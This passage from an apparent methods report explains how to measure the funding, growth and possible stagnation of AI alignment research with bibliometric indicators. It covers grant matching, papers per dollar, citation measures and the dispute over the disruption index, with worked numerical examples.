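Matching by institution also misses people who work alone, such as Neel Nanda, who received $70,000 from Open Philanthropy for independent interpretability research. Matching by author would find his papers, but he later joined Google DeepMind, and counting papers over too long a period would credit the grant with work he did there.

New organisations are also hard to match because OpenAlex may have no record of them, and its program can assign their papers to an organisation with a similar name. It has credited work from the University of Arizona's Optical Sciences Center to a company called Optical Sciences. Papers from Resolution, a new alignment organisation, could be misassigned in a similar way.

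Combining the methods gives much better results. OpenAlex traced the work of a small Canadian funder, the Tula Foundation, and its Hakai Institute by searching funder records, affiliations, full texts, datasets and the name of the island where the institute has a field station. A language model reviewed all 1,684 candidates, and a person checked every rejection and a sample of the acceptances. They removed 170 false matches, including papers on a protein called Hakai, papers from universities in the Russian city of Tula, and a paper from 1985, 16 years before the foundation existed.

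The search found 90% of the publications on the institute's own list, which is a good result given that authors credit the institute inconsistently. However, the person who ran it had worked at the institute and knew which names to try. Linking an alignment funder's grants to papers would need a similar search. Each candidate match would need to be checked by hand, even if a language model has judged it, because Dalsgaard and colleagues found that language models tended to confuse organisations and to be confidently wrong when judging matches.

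### General support, fellowships and delays

General support grants rarely appear in papers' acknowledgements. They pay for salaries, rent and computing across an organisation, and a researcher there may thank only the employer or nobody. SFF recommended about $144 million in grants between 2020 and 2025, yet no philanthropic funder other than Open Philanthropy was acknowledged in more than about ten of the conference papers. Some of SFF's money paid for work that produces no conference papers, but general support probably also helps explain why SFF was acknowledged so rarely.

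Regranting also hides the original source. If FAR AI passes on money from Open Philanthropy, the researcher who receives it may thank only FAR AI.

A fellow's funder, host and listed affiliation can all differ. A student might receive a stipend from a fellowship programme that Coefficient Giving supports, work with a mentor at a company, and list a university on the paper. A funder can also support the same researcher's work through more than one award. Open Philanthropy gave FAR AI $50,000 for interpretability research with Alex Tamkin, who already held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. If the acknowledgements in a resulting paper name only Open Philanthropy, an analyst cannot tell whether they refer to the grant, the fellowship or both.

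The delay between a grant and its papers causes problems even when every link is correct. Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose's interpretability work. Papers from such a grant may appear at any time during those years and for some time afterwards.

Dividing one year's papers by the same year's grants can therefore create a false trend. Suppose every $1 million produces four papers, all of which appear two years after the award. Funding doubles each year until year four and then stays level:

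| Year | Grants awarded | Papers published | Papers per $1M awarded that year | Papers per $1M awarded two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2M | – | – | – |
| 2 | $4M | – | – | – |
| 3 | $8M | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | $16M | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | $16M | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | $16M | 64 | 4 | 4 |

The ratio of papers to same-year funding quadruples between years four and six only because funding stops growing, which makes researchers seem four times as productive. If Coefficient's commitments more than double in 2026, as it expects, the ratio will fall even if the new grants are just as productive as the old ones.

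The delay between award and publication varies from grant to grant, so shifting every grant's date by two years is not enough. It is better to follow all the grants awarded in one year and count their papers over a fixed period, such as three years from each award.

### Papers per dollar in interpretability

The funding dataset whose compiler also ran the arXiv keyword search includes a comparison of papers and money by topic. It appears to show that interpretability has 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict. For each topic, the ratio is

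*R* = *P*ᵢ / (*M*ᵢ × *P*/*M*).

*P*ᵢ is the number of papers on the topic and *M*ᵢ is the grant money tagged with it. *P* and *M* are the totals for all topics, so *P*/*M* is the average number of papers per dollar. A topic with exactly that average has a ratio *R* of 1. For interpretability, *M*ᵢ is $1.04 million and *R* is 36.9.

The compiler's search found 657 interpretability papers from 2025. Even if the $1.04 million had paid for nothing else, it would have provided less than $1,600 per paper, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. Companies pay their own interpretability teams, universities pay professors, and general support grants have no topic tag. The ratio includes papers regardless of who paid for them, but only the grants that the compiler found and tagged.

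One investment is enough to reverse the result. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes a funding round for an interpretability company whose investors include Anthropic. The dataset includes this round but deliberately separates it from grants, as it does other venture capital. This is reasonable, but the company also does research, so excluding the whole sum from grants leaves out some research funding.

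Including the investment raises interpretability's money from $1.04 million to $51.04 million. It also raises the total for all topics from about $680 million to $730 million, so

*R* = 36.9 × (1.04 / 51.04) × (730 / 680) ≈ 0.8.

Interpretability now has slightly fewer papers than its money predicts, although the number of papers has not changed. Other defensible choices give other answers:

| Money counted for interpretability | Amount | *R* |
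|---|---|---|
| Tagged grants | $1.04M | 37 |
| Tagged grants and Open Philanthropy's grants to EleutherAI and for Bau's research | $4.8M | 8 |
| The same grants and NSF's $9M | $13.8M | 2.8 |
| Tagged grants and Goodfire's $50M | $51.0M | 0.8 |
| Tagged grants and both Goodfire rounds | $201.0M | 0.25 |

The last row adds the $150 million that Goodfire raised in 2026, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Treating all startups alike would mean also counting the dataset's investments in the other four safety and security startups, which would raise the ratio with Goodfire's $50 million from 0.8 to about 1.0.

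The EleutherAI grant and the grant for Bau's research are each larger than the whole tagged total, so the compiler must have missed them or filed them under another topic. This makes the ratio of 37 hard to defend even without counting venture capital. But 8 isn't a reliable replacement, because adding missing grants to one topic and not the others lowers its ratio unfairly. If the same share of money were missing from every topic, the ratio would still be 37.

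The paper count is also uncertain. If the compiler had kept "interpretability" as a standalone search term, the topic would have looked even more underfunded.

### Ratios that can be defended

A ratio of papers to money is defensible only if both cover the same work. When companies pay for much of the research, grants alone are therefore not enough to compare topics. A single ratio for the whole field isn't defensible either, at least until companies disclose what they spend.

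Counting the papers that acknowledge a funder is safer because it doesn't use dollar amounts. A search found acknowledgements of Open Philanthropy in 120 of about 2,300 conference safety papers, or 5%. This is roughly a lower bound, since the search probably missed more acknowledgements than it wrongly counted. If it found only 64% of the acknowledgements, as OpenAlex did in the hand check, the true share would be about 8%. An analyst should measure the search's recall by reading a random sample of the papers.

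Papers per dollar can be a useful measure for project grants if the analyst chooses one funder and one award year and follows every grant for the same period. Suppose a funder awarded ten project grants totaling $5 million in 2023. Twelve papers published within three years of the awards acknowledge the grants, and six of these also acknowledge one other funder. The same researchers published another 18 papers on the same subjects without acknowledging the grants.

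| Papers counted | Papers | Papers per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged, with credit divided equally between funders | 9 | 1.8 |
| Acknowledged, with full credit | 12 | 2.4 |
| Acknowledged or by the same researchers on the same subject | 30 | 6.0 |

The analyst should report a range of 1.8 to 6.0 and explain what each end includes. The midpoint has no special meaning, because nobody knows how many of the 18 unacknowledged papers the grants paid for. Asking the ten recipients which of those papers the grants paid for could narrow the range more than any software improvement.

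For general support grants, it is best to compare an organisation's total spending with its total output. If an institute spends $10 million a year and publishes 20 papers, it produces two papers per $1 million. A funder that supplied $4 million of the budget can report that it paid for 40% of the institute's work, but it cannot attribute specific papers to its grant. The spending and papers should come from matching periods, allowing for the delay between spending and publication.

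Even a well-made ratio of papers to dollars leaves out a grant's other outputs. The $737,000 grant that Good Ventures lists also paid for course materials and a mentorship programme, and NSF's $9 million pays for a research platform that other scientists can use. Ranking these grants by papers per dollar would undervalue them, so an analyst should compare only grants with similar purposes and list their other outputs separately.

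## Computing the indicators from papers, citations and authors

An analyst can compute seven further indicators from dated papers, reference lists and author records. All the data should come from one snapshot, and the same classifier should sort the papers from every year. Each result that would suggest a stalled field could also occur in a healthy one, so the analyst has to compute several indicators and check the other explanations one by one.

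Citation counts also need a fixed period, such as the first 24 months after each paper appears. *Cited references and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as two different knowledge representations* examines research on the amyloid hypothesis, which attributes Alzheimer's disease to a build-up of protein in the brain. Newer papers in this research had steadily fewer citations each. There had been less time for others to cite them, but interest in the hypothesis may also have been fading, and citations per paper alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

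### Growth relative to all AI research

If *A*ₜ is the number of alignment papers in year *t* and *N*ₜ is the number of all AI papers, relative growth is

*G* = (*A*ₜ / *A*ₜ₋₁) / (*N*ₜ / *N*ₜ₋₁).

A *G* above 1 means that alignment research is growing faster than AI research as a whole. The calculation needs only the date of each paper's first version and a label for whether it belongs in the corpus. For safety papers in Silva and Oduro's conference count, *G* was 2.7 in 2024 and 1.6 in 2025.

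*G* should eventually drop below 1 in a stalled field as researchers move elsewhere, but this can take decades, as it did in research on depression genes. A low value can also mean that the rest of AI research is growing very fast. If alignment papers increase by 20% while all AI papers increase by 50%, *G* is 0.8 even though alignment research is growing quickly. The most damaging data fault is a classifier whose accuracy varies from year to year.

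### Outside use

Outside use is the share of citations that come from papers beyond the corpus:

*U* = *C*ₒᵤₜ / *C*ₐₗₗ.

Here *C*ₐₗₗ is the number of citations to the field's papers, excluding self-citations, and *C*ₒᵤₜ is the number of these that come from outside the field. The analyst needs citation links, a corpus label for every citing paper, and author identifiers to remove self-citations.

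*U* falls when researchers in a stalled field increasingly cite only one another, but it also falls when a healthy field grows. Suppose a field's papers receive 500 citations from inside the field and 500 from outside. If the field doubles in size and inside citations double with it, *U* falls from 50% to 33%, although outsiders cite the work as often as before.

The analyst should therefore divide *U* by the same figure for a field of equal size, with similar growth and citation habits. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* reports that the median computer science paper from 2009 had 4 citations after five years, while the median environmental science paper had 13. Another branch of AI, such as machine translation, would make a better comparison than a branch of ecology.

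Randomised networks provide a second baseline. To test whether safety and ethics researchers kept to their own groups, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the group labels 1,000 times without changing who had written papers with whom. They also randomly rewired the links between authors while keeping each author's number of links the same. In both tests, the real network was more divided than expected by chance. An analyst can do the same with citations, but almost any field will cite itself more than expected by chance, so comparing it with a matched field is a stricter test.

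Missed papers distort outside use more than anything else, because they count as outside papers. If every citation comes from another alignment paper but the classifier finds only 80% of alignment papers, *U* will be about 20% when it should be zero. Raising recall to 90% would then halve *U* without any change in who cites the work.

An outside citation may also be only a passing mention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how much each safety or ethics paper engaged with the other field, from 1 for no mention to 4 for papers about the relationship between the two fields. A passing citation scored 2. An analyst could apply a similar scale to outside citations and count only those that score 3 or 4.

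### Age of references and a fixed canon

The age of a reference is the citing paper's year minus the cited paper's year. For each year, the analyst takes the median age across all references in the corpus and subtracts the median for all AI papers:

*R* = median(*y*_citing − *y*_cited) for alignment − the same median for AI.

Computing *R* requires reference lists and a date for every cited work. *R* should rise in a stalled field, because researchers keep citing old papers when little new work is worth citing.

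References in a young field will also get older because the field accumulates more past work to cite. In a field that began in 2016, a paper from 2018 can cite only two years of the field's work, while a paper from 2026 can cite a decade of it. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that references have been getting older across science for about a century. Some fields also keep using their classics. In sociology, for example, Karl Marx and Émile Durkheim remain among the most-cited authors.

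Small differences in the age of cited literature deserve little weight. Larrègue and Gingras criticise a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cui and colleagues, who concluded that American scientists began citing older literature because the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994. The comparison with Britain was statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999, when the gap was about 0.3 years.

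The worst data error is missing recent references, such as forum posts and new preprints. Suppose a paper's ten references are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 years old, so their median age is 1.5 years. If the database omits three forum posts aged 0, 0 and 1, the median doubles to 3 years.

A related sign of stagnation is a list of most-cited papers that stops changing. Chu and Evans found that citations in large fields concentrate on such a list. In electrical engineering, the top 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. Over the same growth, the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers kept their yearly number of citations, while citations to papers just outside the top 1% fell by about 17% a year.

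Chu and Evans suggest two causes. Overloaded readers interpret new work through papers they already know, so authors build their arguments around those papers. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention before any of them can spread. Papers from 1980 that reached the top 0.1% took a predicted median of nine years to get there in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field publishing 100,000. This suggests that successful papers in large fields rarely gained recognition gradually.

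Field size is only part of the explanation. The correlation between one year's top 50 and the next year's is 0.49 higher in a field publishing 100,000 papers a year than in one publishing 1,000. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare years within each subject, allowing for the passage of time, and find that a tenfold increase in papers adds only 0.09, about as much as the passage of 15 years. A hundredfold increase would therefore add 0.18, little more than a third of the 0.49 difference.

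Based on these figures, alignment research should have a correlation of about 0.25, since the three-conference count for 2026 was 999 safety papers. A correlation of 0.7 would be a warning, because the field is too small for its size to explain a value that high.

### Change of topics

If *p*ₖ,ₜ is the share of papers on topic *k* in year *t*, the change in topics is

*T* = ½ × the sum over all topics of |*p*ₖ,ₜ − *p*ₖ,ₜ₋₁|.

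*T* is the share of papers that would have to switch topic to turn last year's mix into this year's. It is 0 if the mix is the same in both years and 1 if the two years have no topics in common. Computing it requires only a year and a topic label for each paper.

A stalled field should have a low *T* for several years while its main questions stay open. A field working patiently on one hard problem will also have a low *T*, and a high *T* may reflect only fashion.

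Changing the topic labels is the worst data fault. If a program regroups the papers every year, *T* will partly measure changes in the grouping. The analyst should label the papers from all years with one fixed set of topics.

Small samples also raise *T*. If a field publishes 50 papers a year spread evenly over ten topics, random variation alone produces a *T* of about 24%. With 1,000 papers a year, it produces about 5%. A growing field will therefore seem to settle into fixed topics even if its researchers change topics as often as before. Drawing a random sample of the same size from each year removes this effect.

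### Absorbed and renamed topics

A topic can drop out of the alignment corpus because it succeeded. The number of arXiv papers on training from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method became the standard way to finish training a commercial language model. Researchers who use the method to make a chatbot more popular have no reason to mention alignment, so a classifier that looks for papers whose main aim is alignment will reject their paper.

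Including these papers can change the measured size of the field. If none of the 1,777 papers were among the 3,813 safety preprints that the same compiler found for 2025 in a separate search, adding them would raise the total by 47%.

Absorption can make nearly every indicator look worse. The corpus loses papers, and some of their authors seem to have quit the field. Outside use rises at first, but it may fall later as the method becomes common knowledge and people stop citing its source. *Chinese Interpreting Studies* describes this process, which researchers call obliteration, and says it is most noticeable in the exact sciences.

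To detect absorption, the analyst should count papers on the topic across all AI research as well as inside the corpus. If the topic is growing overall but shrinking inside the corpus, other researchers have probably taken it over. If it is shrinking in both, alignment researchers may have abandoned it or finished the work, and someone has to read the papers to find out which.

Renaming causes a similar error. The compiler's log of notable events has no entry for reward modelling after 2017, although research on it continued as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Conversely, searches for "agent foundations" find very little on arXiv before 2024, because the work is older than the name. Citations can reveal the connection, since papers that use the new name often cite those that used the old one.

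Absorption is good evidence that a method is useful, but it does not establish that the method solved the alignment problem its inventors had in mind, because companies may have adopted it for commercial reasons.

### Authors entering and leaving

The entry rate is the share of a year's authors who have never published in the corpus before. The exit rate is the share of a year's authors who publish nothing more in it during a fixed period, such as the next two years:

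*E* = new authors / all authors that year

*X* = authors who do not return / all authors that year

Both rates require author identifiers and each author's earlier papers. A stalled field should attract fewer newcomers and lose more of its existing authors.

Most authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection wrote only one paper, but many had only just arrived, so counting them all as having left would exaggerate the exit rate. If a field gains 100 new authors in its first year, then 200, 400 and 800 in the next three, more than half of the 1,500 authors arrived in the final year and have had little chance to write a second paper. The analyst must therefore give every author the same length of time to publish again.

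People may also leave the data without leaving the field, for example by joining a company that publishes less. Jurowetzki and colleagues studied 143,000 AI researchers and found that moves from universities to companies were increasing, and that researchers produced less cited and less novel work the longer they stayed in industry (summarised by Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*). Restrictions on publishing could explain some of that decline.

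The worst data fault is the splitting of one author's papers between several identifiers, which creates false departures as well as false newcomers.

### Output per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the rate of improvement in something measurable, divided by the number of researchers working on it:

research productivity = (Δ*Q* / *Q*) / *S*.

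*Q* is what researchers are trying to improve, and Δ*Q* is its improvement over a year. *S* is the effective number of researchers, which Bloom and colleagues calculate by dividing research spending by the average wage of skilled workers. This gives less weight to researchers who earn less and includes spending on equipment.

Their best-known example is the number of transistors on a computer chip, which grew by about 35% a year from 1971. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by the same factor. Estimates of the fall range from 8-fold under the narrowest measure of the industry's research to 26-fold under the broadest, depending on whose spending is counted.

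Alignment has no measure of progress comparable to transistor counts, and papers are a poor substitute. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues treat publications as a measure of effort and divide the years of life saved by the number of papers. By that reasoning, papers per researcher is a ratio of two measures of effort.

Paper counts can be misleading even as a measure of effort. Between 1975 and 2006, cancer publications rose 3.5-fold and clinical trials 14.1-fold. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 when they counted all publications, but by a factor of 4.8 when they counted only trials.

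Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Counting Clinical Trials*, argue that such counts of trials are unreliable. Bloom and colleagues used labels that also matched reviews and other papers that only discuss trials, and such papers became more common over time. Durvasula and colleagues had large language models label a sample of abstracts, then trained smaller models on those labels. The smaller models had error rates below 5% and found about 150,000 reports of trials from 2010 to 2022, with no clear rise over the period. Their data begin after the cancer figures end, so they don't show how much of the earlier fall was real, but they do show that a poor classifier can make productivity appear to fall.

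To measure research productivity in alignment, an analyst could choose one measurable aim, such as reducing the rate at which models fail a fixed test, and divide each year's percentage reduction by the number of full-time researchers working on it. In a stalled field, productivity falls and progress slows. Falling productivity alone is a weaker sign, since chips kept improving on schedule while the productivity of chip research fell sharply.

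The benign explanation is that researchers solved the easy problems first. Some researchers may also be duplicating one another's work. Bloom and colleagues test for this duplication by raising *S* to the power of ¾, which would reduce the 18-fold fall for chips to about 9-fold.

The most harmful data error is undercounting researchers in the early years, which makes productivity seem to fall faster than it did. Alignment data are prone to this error because many early researchers published only on forums.

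### The disruption index

The disruption index, also called the CD index, measures whether later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* describes a disruptive paper as one that draws attention away from its sources, and a consolidating paper as one that reinforces them. The formula is

*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ).

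Here the focal paper is the one being scored, and *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources. *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its sources, and *n*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of its sources but not the focal paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. To compute it, the analyst needs complete reference lists for the focal paper and all the later papers.

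Suppose six later papers cite only the focal paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only its sources. The score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. If the focal paper's reference list is missing from the database, the two papers that cite both seem to cite only the focal paper, and the two that cite only its sources drop out of the calculation. The score becomes 8 / 8 = 1, the maximum.

A stalled field should have a falling average score, because new papers add to established work without replacing it. But Chu and Evans found that scores also tend to fall as a field grows. A field that is steadily improving a good method will have low scores too.

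Citing a single popular source can also hide a paper's effect. If the focal paper in the example had cited a famous paper on neural networks, *n*ₖ might be 2,000 instead of 2, and the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.002. Some researchers therefore leave *n*ₖ out, which gives 0.5 in either case. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) notes that many versions of the index are about equally defensible and may give different results.

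### The dispute over declining disruption

In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that both had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. The decline appeared in every discipline. According to *In search of innovative potential*, one proposed reason is that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Another is that newcomers now need longer training to reach the frontier.

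*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the decline to missing references. A fault in the plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 from a chart, although they remained in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers from the analysis, the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost disappeared.

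Holst and colleagues could not see how many references the papers with a score of 1 had, so they turned to another database, where 97% of papers with that score had no recorded references. They checked 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references in the original document. Records with missing references became rarer as databases improved, which pulled the average score down. The same decline appeared when they rewired the citations at random.

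Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics' database was at fault. About 20% of the records they could match to another source were not research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had correct references for 45 of them.

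Park and colleagues also repeated the analysis with an adjustment for papers without references. The predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the difference in score between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They argue that the random rewiring is a poor test because it leaves *n*ₖ almost unchanged. When they dropped *n*ₖ from the formula, scores fell in the real network but stayed flat in the random ones.

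The reply makes a good case that some decline remains, but missing references can clearly create a false one. An analyst should exclude papers with no recorded references, along with editorials and other non-research items. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) partly does this by scoring only papers with both references and citations.

The wider evidence also favours a decline. Wu and colleagues list 105 studies, most of which found a decline, including some that used the text of patents or the similarity of products instead of citations. However, the list comes from the same research group as the 2023 paper, and many of the studies use the same databases and formulas, so they could have the same faults. One study on the list, by Petersen and colleagues, found no meaningful trend between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for other factors. Tang and colleagues found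 that AI research became more disruptive after 2014.

Larrègue and Gingras make the more basic objection that the index does not measure innovation. A paper with only three later papers in the calculation can score 0.33 if two cite it without its sources and one cites it with them. When they ranked countries using Cui and colleagues' data, Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers. China was 66th, with 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that small research systems may have different citation habits or prefer national sources. Missing references could also contribute, since Zhou, Liang and Acuna found them especially common in less prestigious journals and institutions in the Global South.

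The index can still persuade people that a field is in trouble. *Business and entrepreneurship is declining as scholarly field* (Naudé, 2025) bases the claim in its title on scores for 68,792 papers. But a paper's score often doesn't match other signs of its importance. *Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts* found that the most-cited papers in computer science and physics tend to have lower scores.

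The index has two further problems for alignment research. Researchers usually count citations over five years, so a paper from 2024 will have no final score until 2029. OpenAlex also drops references to forum posts, so a paper that cites only forum posts will have no recorded references and will score 1 as soon as someone cites it. As alignment researchers cite more formal papers and fewer posts, the average score will fall even if the research is just as original. The index is therefore the weakest of the seven indicators, and funders should not use it to decide whether a programme keeps its funding.

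### A full calculation for one agenda

A hypothetical research agenda on getting AI agents to accept shutdown has three topics: training agents to accept it, testing whether they do, and theory.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the corpus | 40 | 60 |
| On training, testing and theory | 20, 12, 8 | 15, 33, 12 |
| All AI papers | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Citations within 12 months | 200 | 300 |
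| Citations from outside | 60 | 60 |
| Outside use in a matched field | 30% | 25% |
| Median age of references | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| Median age in all AI papers | 2.5 years | 2.6 years |
| Authors | 100 | 150 |
| New authors | 50 | 90 |
| Full-time researchers | 30 | 50 |
| Failure rate on a fixed test, start to end of year | 40% to 30% | 30% to 24% |

All 60 returning authors in year two also published in year one. With only 12 months of citations, the analyst calculates a provisional disruption index for each year's most-cited paper. For the year-one paper, 30 later papers cite it but not its sources, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only its sources. For the year-two paper, the numbers are 20, 20 and 60.

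| Indicator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative growth | (60 / 40) / (25,000 / 20,000) | 1.2 |
| Outside use | 60 / 200, then 60 / 300 | 30%, then 20% |
| Outside use compared with the matched field | 30 / 30, then 20 / 25 | 1.0, then 0.8 |
| Age of references compared with all AI | 2.0 − 2.5, then 2.6 − 2.6 | −0.5 years, then 0 |
| Change of topics | ½ × (25% + 25% + 0%) | 25% |
| Entry of authors | 50 / 100, then 90 / 150 | 50%, then 60% |
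| Exit of authors after one year | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Research productivity | 25% / 30, then 20% / 50 | 0.83%, then 0.40% |
| Provisional disruption | (30 − 10) / 100, then (20 − 20) / 100 | 0.2, then 0 |

The agenda is growing and attracting newcomers, but outsiders use less of its work, two fifths of its authors have left, and its research productivity has halved. A funder might conclude that the agenda has stalled.

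The analyst then searches all AI papers for the training method and finds 10 more papers in year one and 90 more in year two. Companies have started using the method to make agents stop when a customer cancels a task, and their papers do not mention alignment. Of the 40 authors who left, 25 now write such papers, so only 15% have stopped working on the subject.

Adding these papers to the corpus doubles relative growth to 2.4 and cuts the change of topics to 10%. It also lowers the measured outside use of the original papers from 25% to 7%, because the added papers' citations to them, 10 in year one and 40 in year two, used to count as outside citations and now count as inside ones.

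The analyst should keep the original corpus and report the companies' citations separately. Leaving the companies' papers out makes a successful method look like a shrinking topic, while including them removes the companies' use of it from the count of outside citations. Citations from everyone else outside the corpus fell from 50 to 20, a loss that the spread of the training method had partly hidden. The analyst should next find out which papers the lost citations went to. If most were on testing or theory, the funder should review those two topics and leave the training work alone.

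## Testing whether the indicators can be trusted

An analyst can calculate every indicator correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about a field. Before giving results to a funder, the analyst should read a sample of the papers, redraw the field's boundary, compare the field with others, try the indicators on fields whose later history is known, and set aside or adjust the years with incomplete records.

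### Reading a random sample

Database records show who cited a paper, but not whether another team repeated the work, whether the authors reported disappointing results, or how openly they stated their uncertainty. To check for these features, the analyst draws a random sample of papers from the corpus and writes a yes-or-no question for each feature, with a rule for doubtful cases. Two people then answer the questions independently.

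*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a July 2026 pilot with ten papers:

| Feature | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| States remaining risks or limits | 9 | 60–98% |
| Tests worst cases or attacks | 4 | 17–69% |
| Discloses materials and methods | 1 | 2–40% |
| Reports results completely | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification | 0 | 0–27.8% |

The last row means that no paper cited a replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Its upper limit comes from the Wilson method, which finds the largest true share *p* that is still compatible with the sample. At 95% confidence, *p* can lie at most *z* = 1.96 standard errors from the observed share. The observed share is zero and the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so at the limit

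*p* = *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives

*p* = *z*² / (*n* + *z*²).

For ten papers the limit is 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%. If a larger sample also contained no verified papers, the limit would fall to 7.1% for 50 papers and 1.9% for 200. The pilot's report concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. That conclusion is a little too strong, since ten papers cannot rule out a rate of one in four.

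The principal investigator, who also proposes a code of practice that would require such verification, coded the pilot alone. The interval accounts for sampling error but not coding errors. If the coder missed half of all verifications, the upper limit would double to about 56%. The full study, now in progress, will cover at least 30 papers and add a second, external coder.

A replication usually appears after the original paper, so the original cannot cite it. The analyst should also search the later papers that cite each sampled paper, covering the same number of years after publication for each one.

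The 40% also depends on how many papers on each subject were in the sample. The four papers that tested worst cases were the three on red-teaming and safety evaluation and the one on robustness, where such tests are the topic. None of the six on human feedback or interpretability tested them. Weighting each subject by its number of papers in Silva and Oduro's conference count would lower the figure to about 32%.

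To track negative results, coders can mark each paper's main finding as positive, negative or mixed. *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science* (Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser, 2022) cites evidence that negative results take longer to publish and, especially in biology and medicine, attract fewer citations. A sample with almost no negative results would be a warning sign, as it was in research on depression genes.

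### Redrawing the boundary

The analyst next recalculates every indicator under the narrow, middle and broad rules and discards any conclusion that changes sign. In this invented example, the figures are changes over two years:

| Indicator | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside use | −6 points | −4 points | −1 point | Fell |
| New authors' share | −5 points | −1 point | +3 points | Discard |
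| Relative age of references | +0.4 years | +0.2 years | +0.3 years | Rose |

The analyst can report that outsiders use less of the field's work, but not that the field is struggling to attract newcomers. The three rules overlap, so three matching signs are weaker evidence than three independent studies. Calculating the indicator separately for the papers that each wider rule adds helps with this, and also shows which papers cause a change of sign.

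A funder interested only in the narrow field can reasonably ignore the broad result, but should choose which boundary to use before seeing any numbers. Otherwise the funder could easily pick whichever one supports a decision already made.

A conclusion that merely disappears under one rule also deserves suspicion. For example, safety's share of AI research grows in the narrow conference counts but not in ETO's broad count.

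### Comparison fields

A fall in the use of alignment research in other fields could be part of a trend across science. Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study which found that new ideas have spread less beyond their home fields over the past four decades. The study links the decline to increasingly technical language.

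To check whether a change in an indicator is unusual, the analyst can rank alignment's change against those of about 20 fields of similar age and size. Suppose the use of alignment research outside the field fell by ten points. The drop is unremarkable if six of the 20 fields fell by at least as much, but it needs an explanation if none did.

The fields should be matched on age and size. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) points out that researchers lacked a common framework for the stages of a field's life, so the analyst has to define age, perhaps as the number of years since the field's hundredth paper. Size should be measured in the year before the test period. A stalled field may have stopped growing, so matching it on its current size would pair it with other small fields and hide the stall.

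Silva and Oduro compare safety with AI ethics because both aim to protect people from AI. The comparison works well for the harms each field studies but less well for the age of references, because ethics draws on the social sciences and humanities, where authors cite older work. Ethics may also be losing researchers to safety. If so, safety would look healthier partly because ethics was shrinking.

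### Fields whose outcome is known

Back-testing means calculating an indicator for past fields, using only papers and citations that existed at the time, and checking whether it would have given a timely warning. The analyst fixes the warning level in advance and includes fields that failed, fields that thrived and fields that looked stalled but recovered. The recovered fields are needed to count false alarms.

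*Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind considered here, covering 28,504 biomedical subfields. Its diffusion index is a graded version of outside use. A program places papers close together if their authors belong to the same network of collaborators, and the index is the average distance between a subfield's papers and the papers that cite them. A second version measures distance by medical subject instead.

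They developed the idea with two papers. A 2002 paper on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells received 55% of its citations in its first five years, and the researchers citing it never became more distant from its authors. Harvard later recommended retracting more than 30 papers from this line of work over false or fabricated data. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 12% of its citations in its first five years, but increasingly distant groups cited it, and the research led to a Nobel Prize.

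Across all the subfields, Kang and colleagues defined collapse as a two-year fall in citations that was exceptionally sharp for that subfield, followed by continued decline. After they adjusted for size, growth and other factors, the odds of collapse were 74% higher for subfields one standard deviation below average in social diffusion than for those one standard deviation above.

That is a strong association but a poor alarm. The table applies their collapse rates at age 20 to 100 typical subfields:

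| Social diffusion | Subfields | Share that collapsed | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 10 | 22.5% | 2.3 |
| Middle | 80 | 13.7% | 11.0 |
| Highest tenth | 10 | 9.1% | 0.9 |

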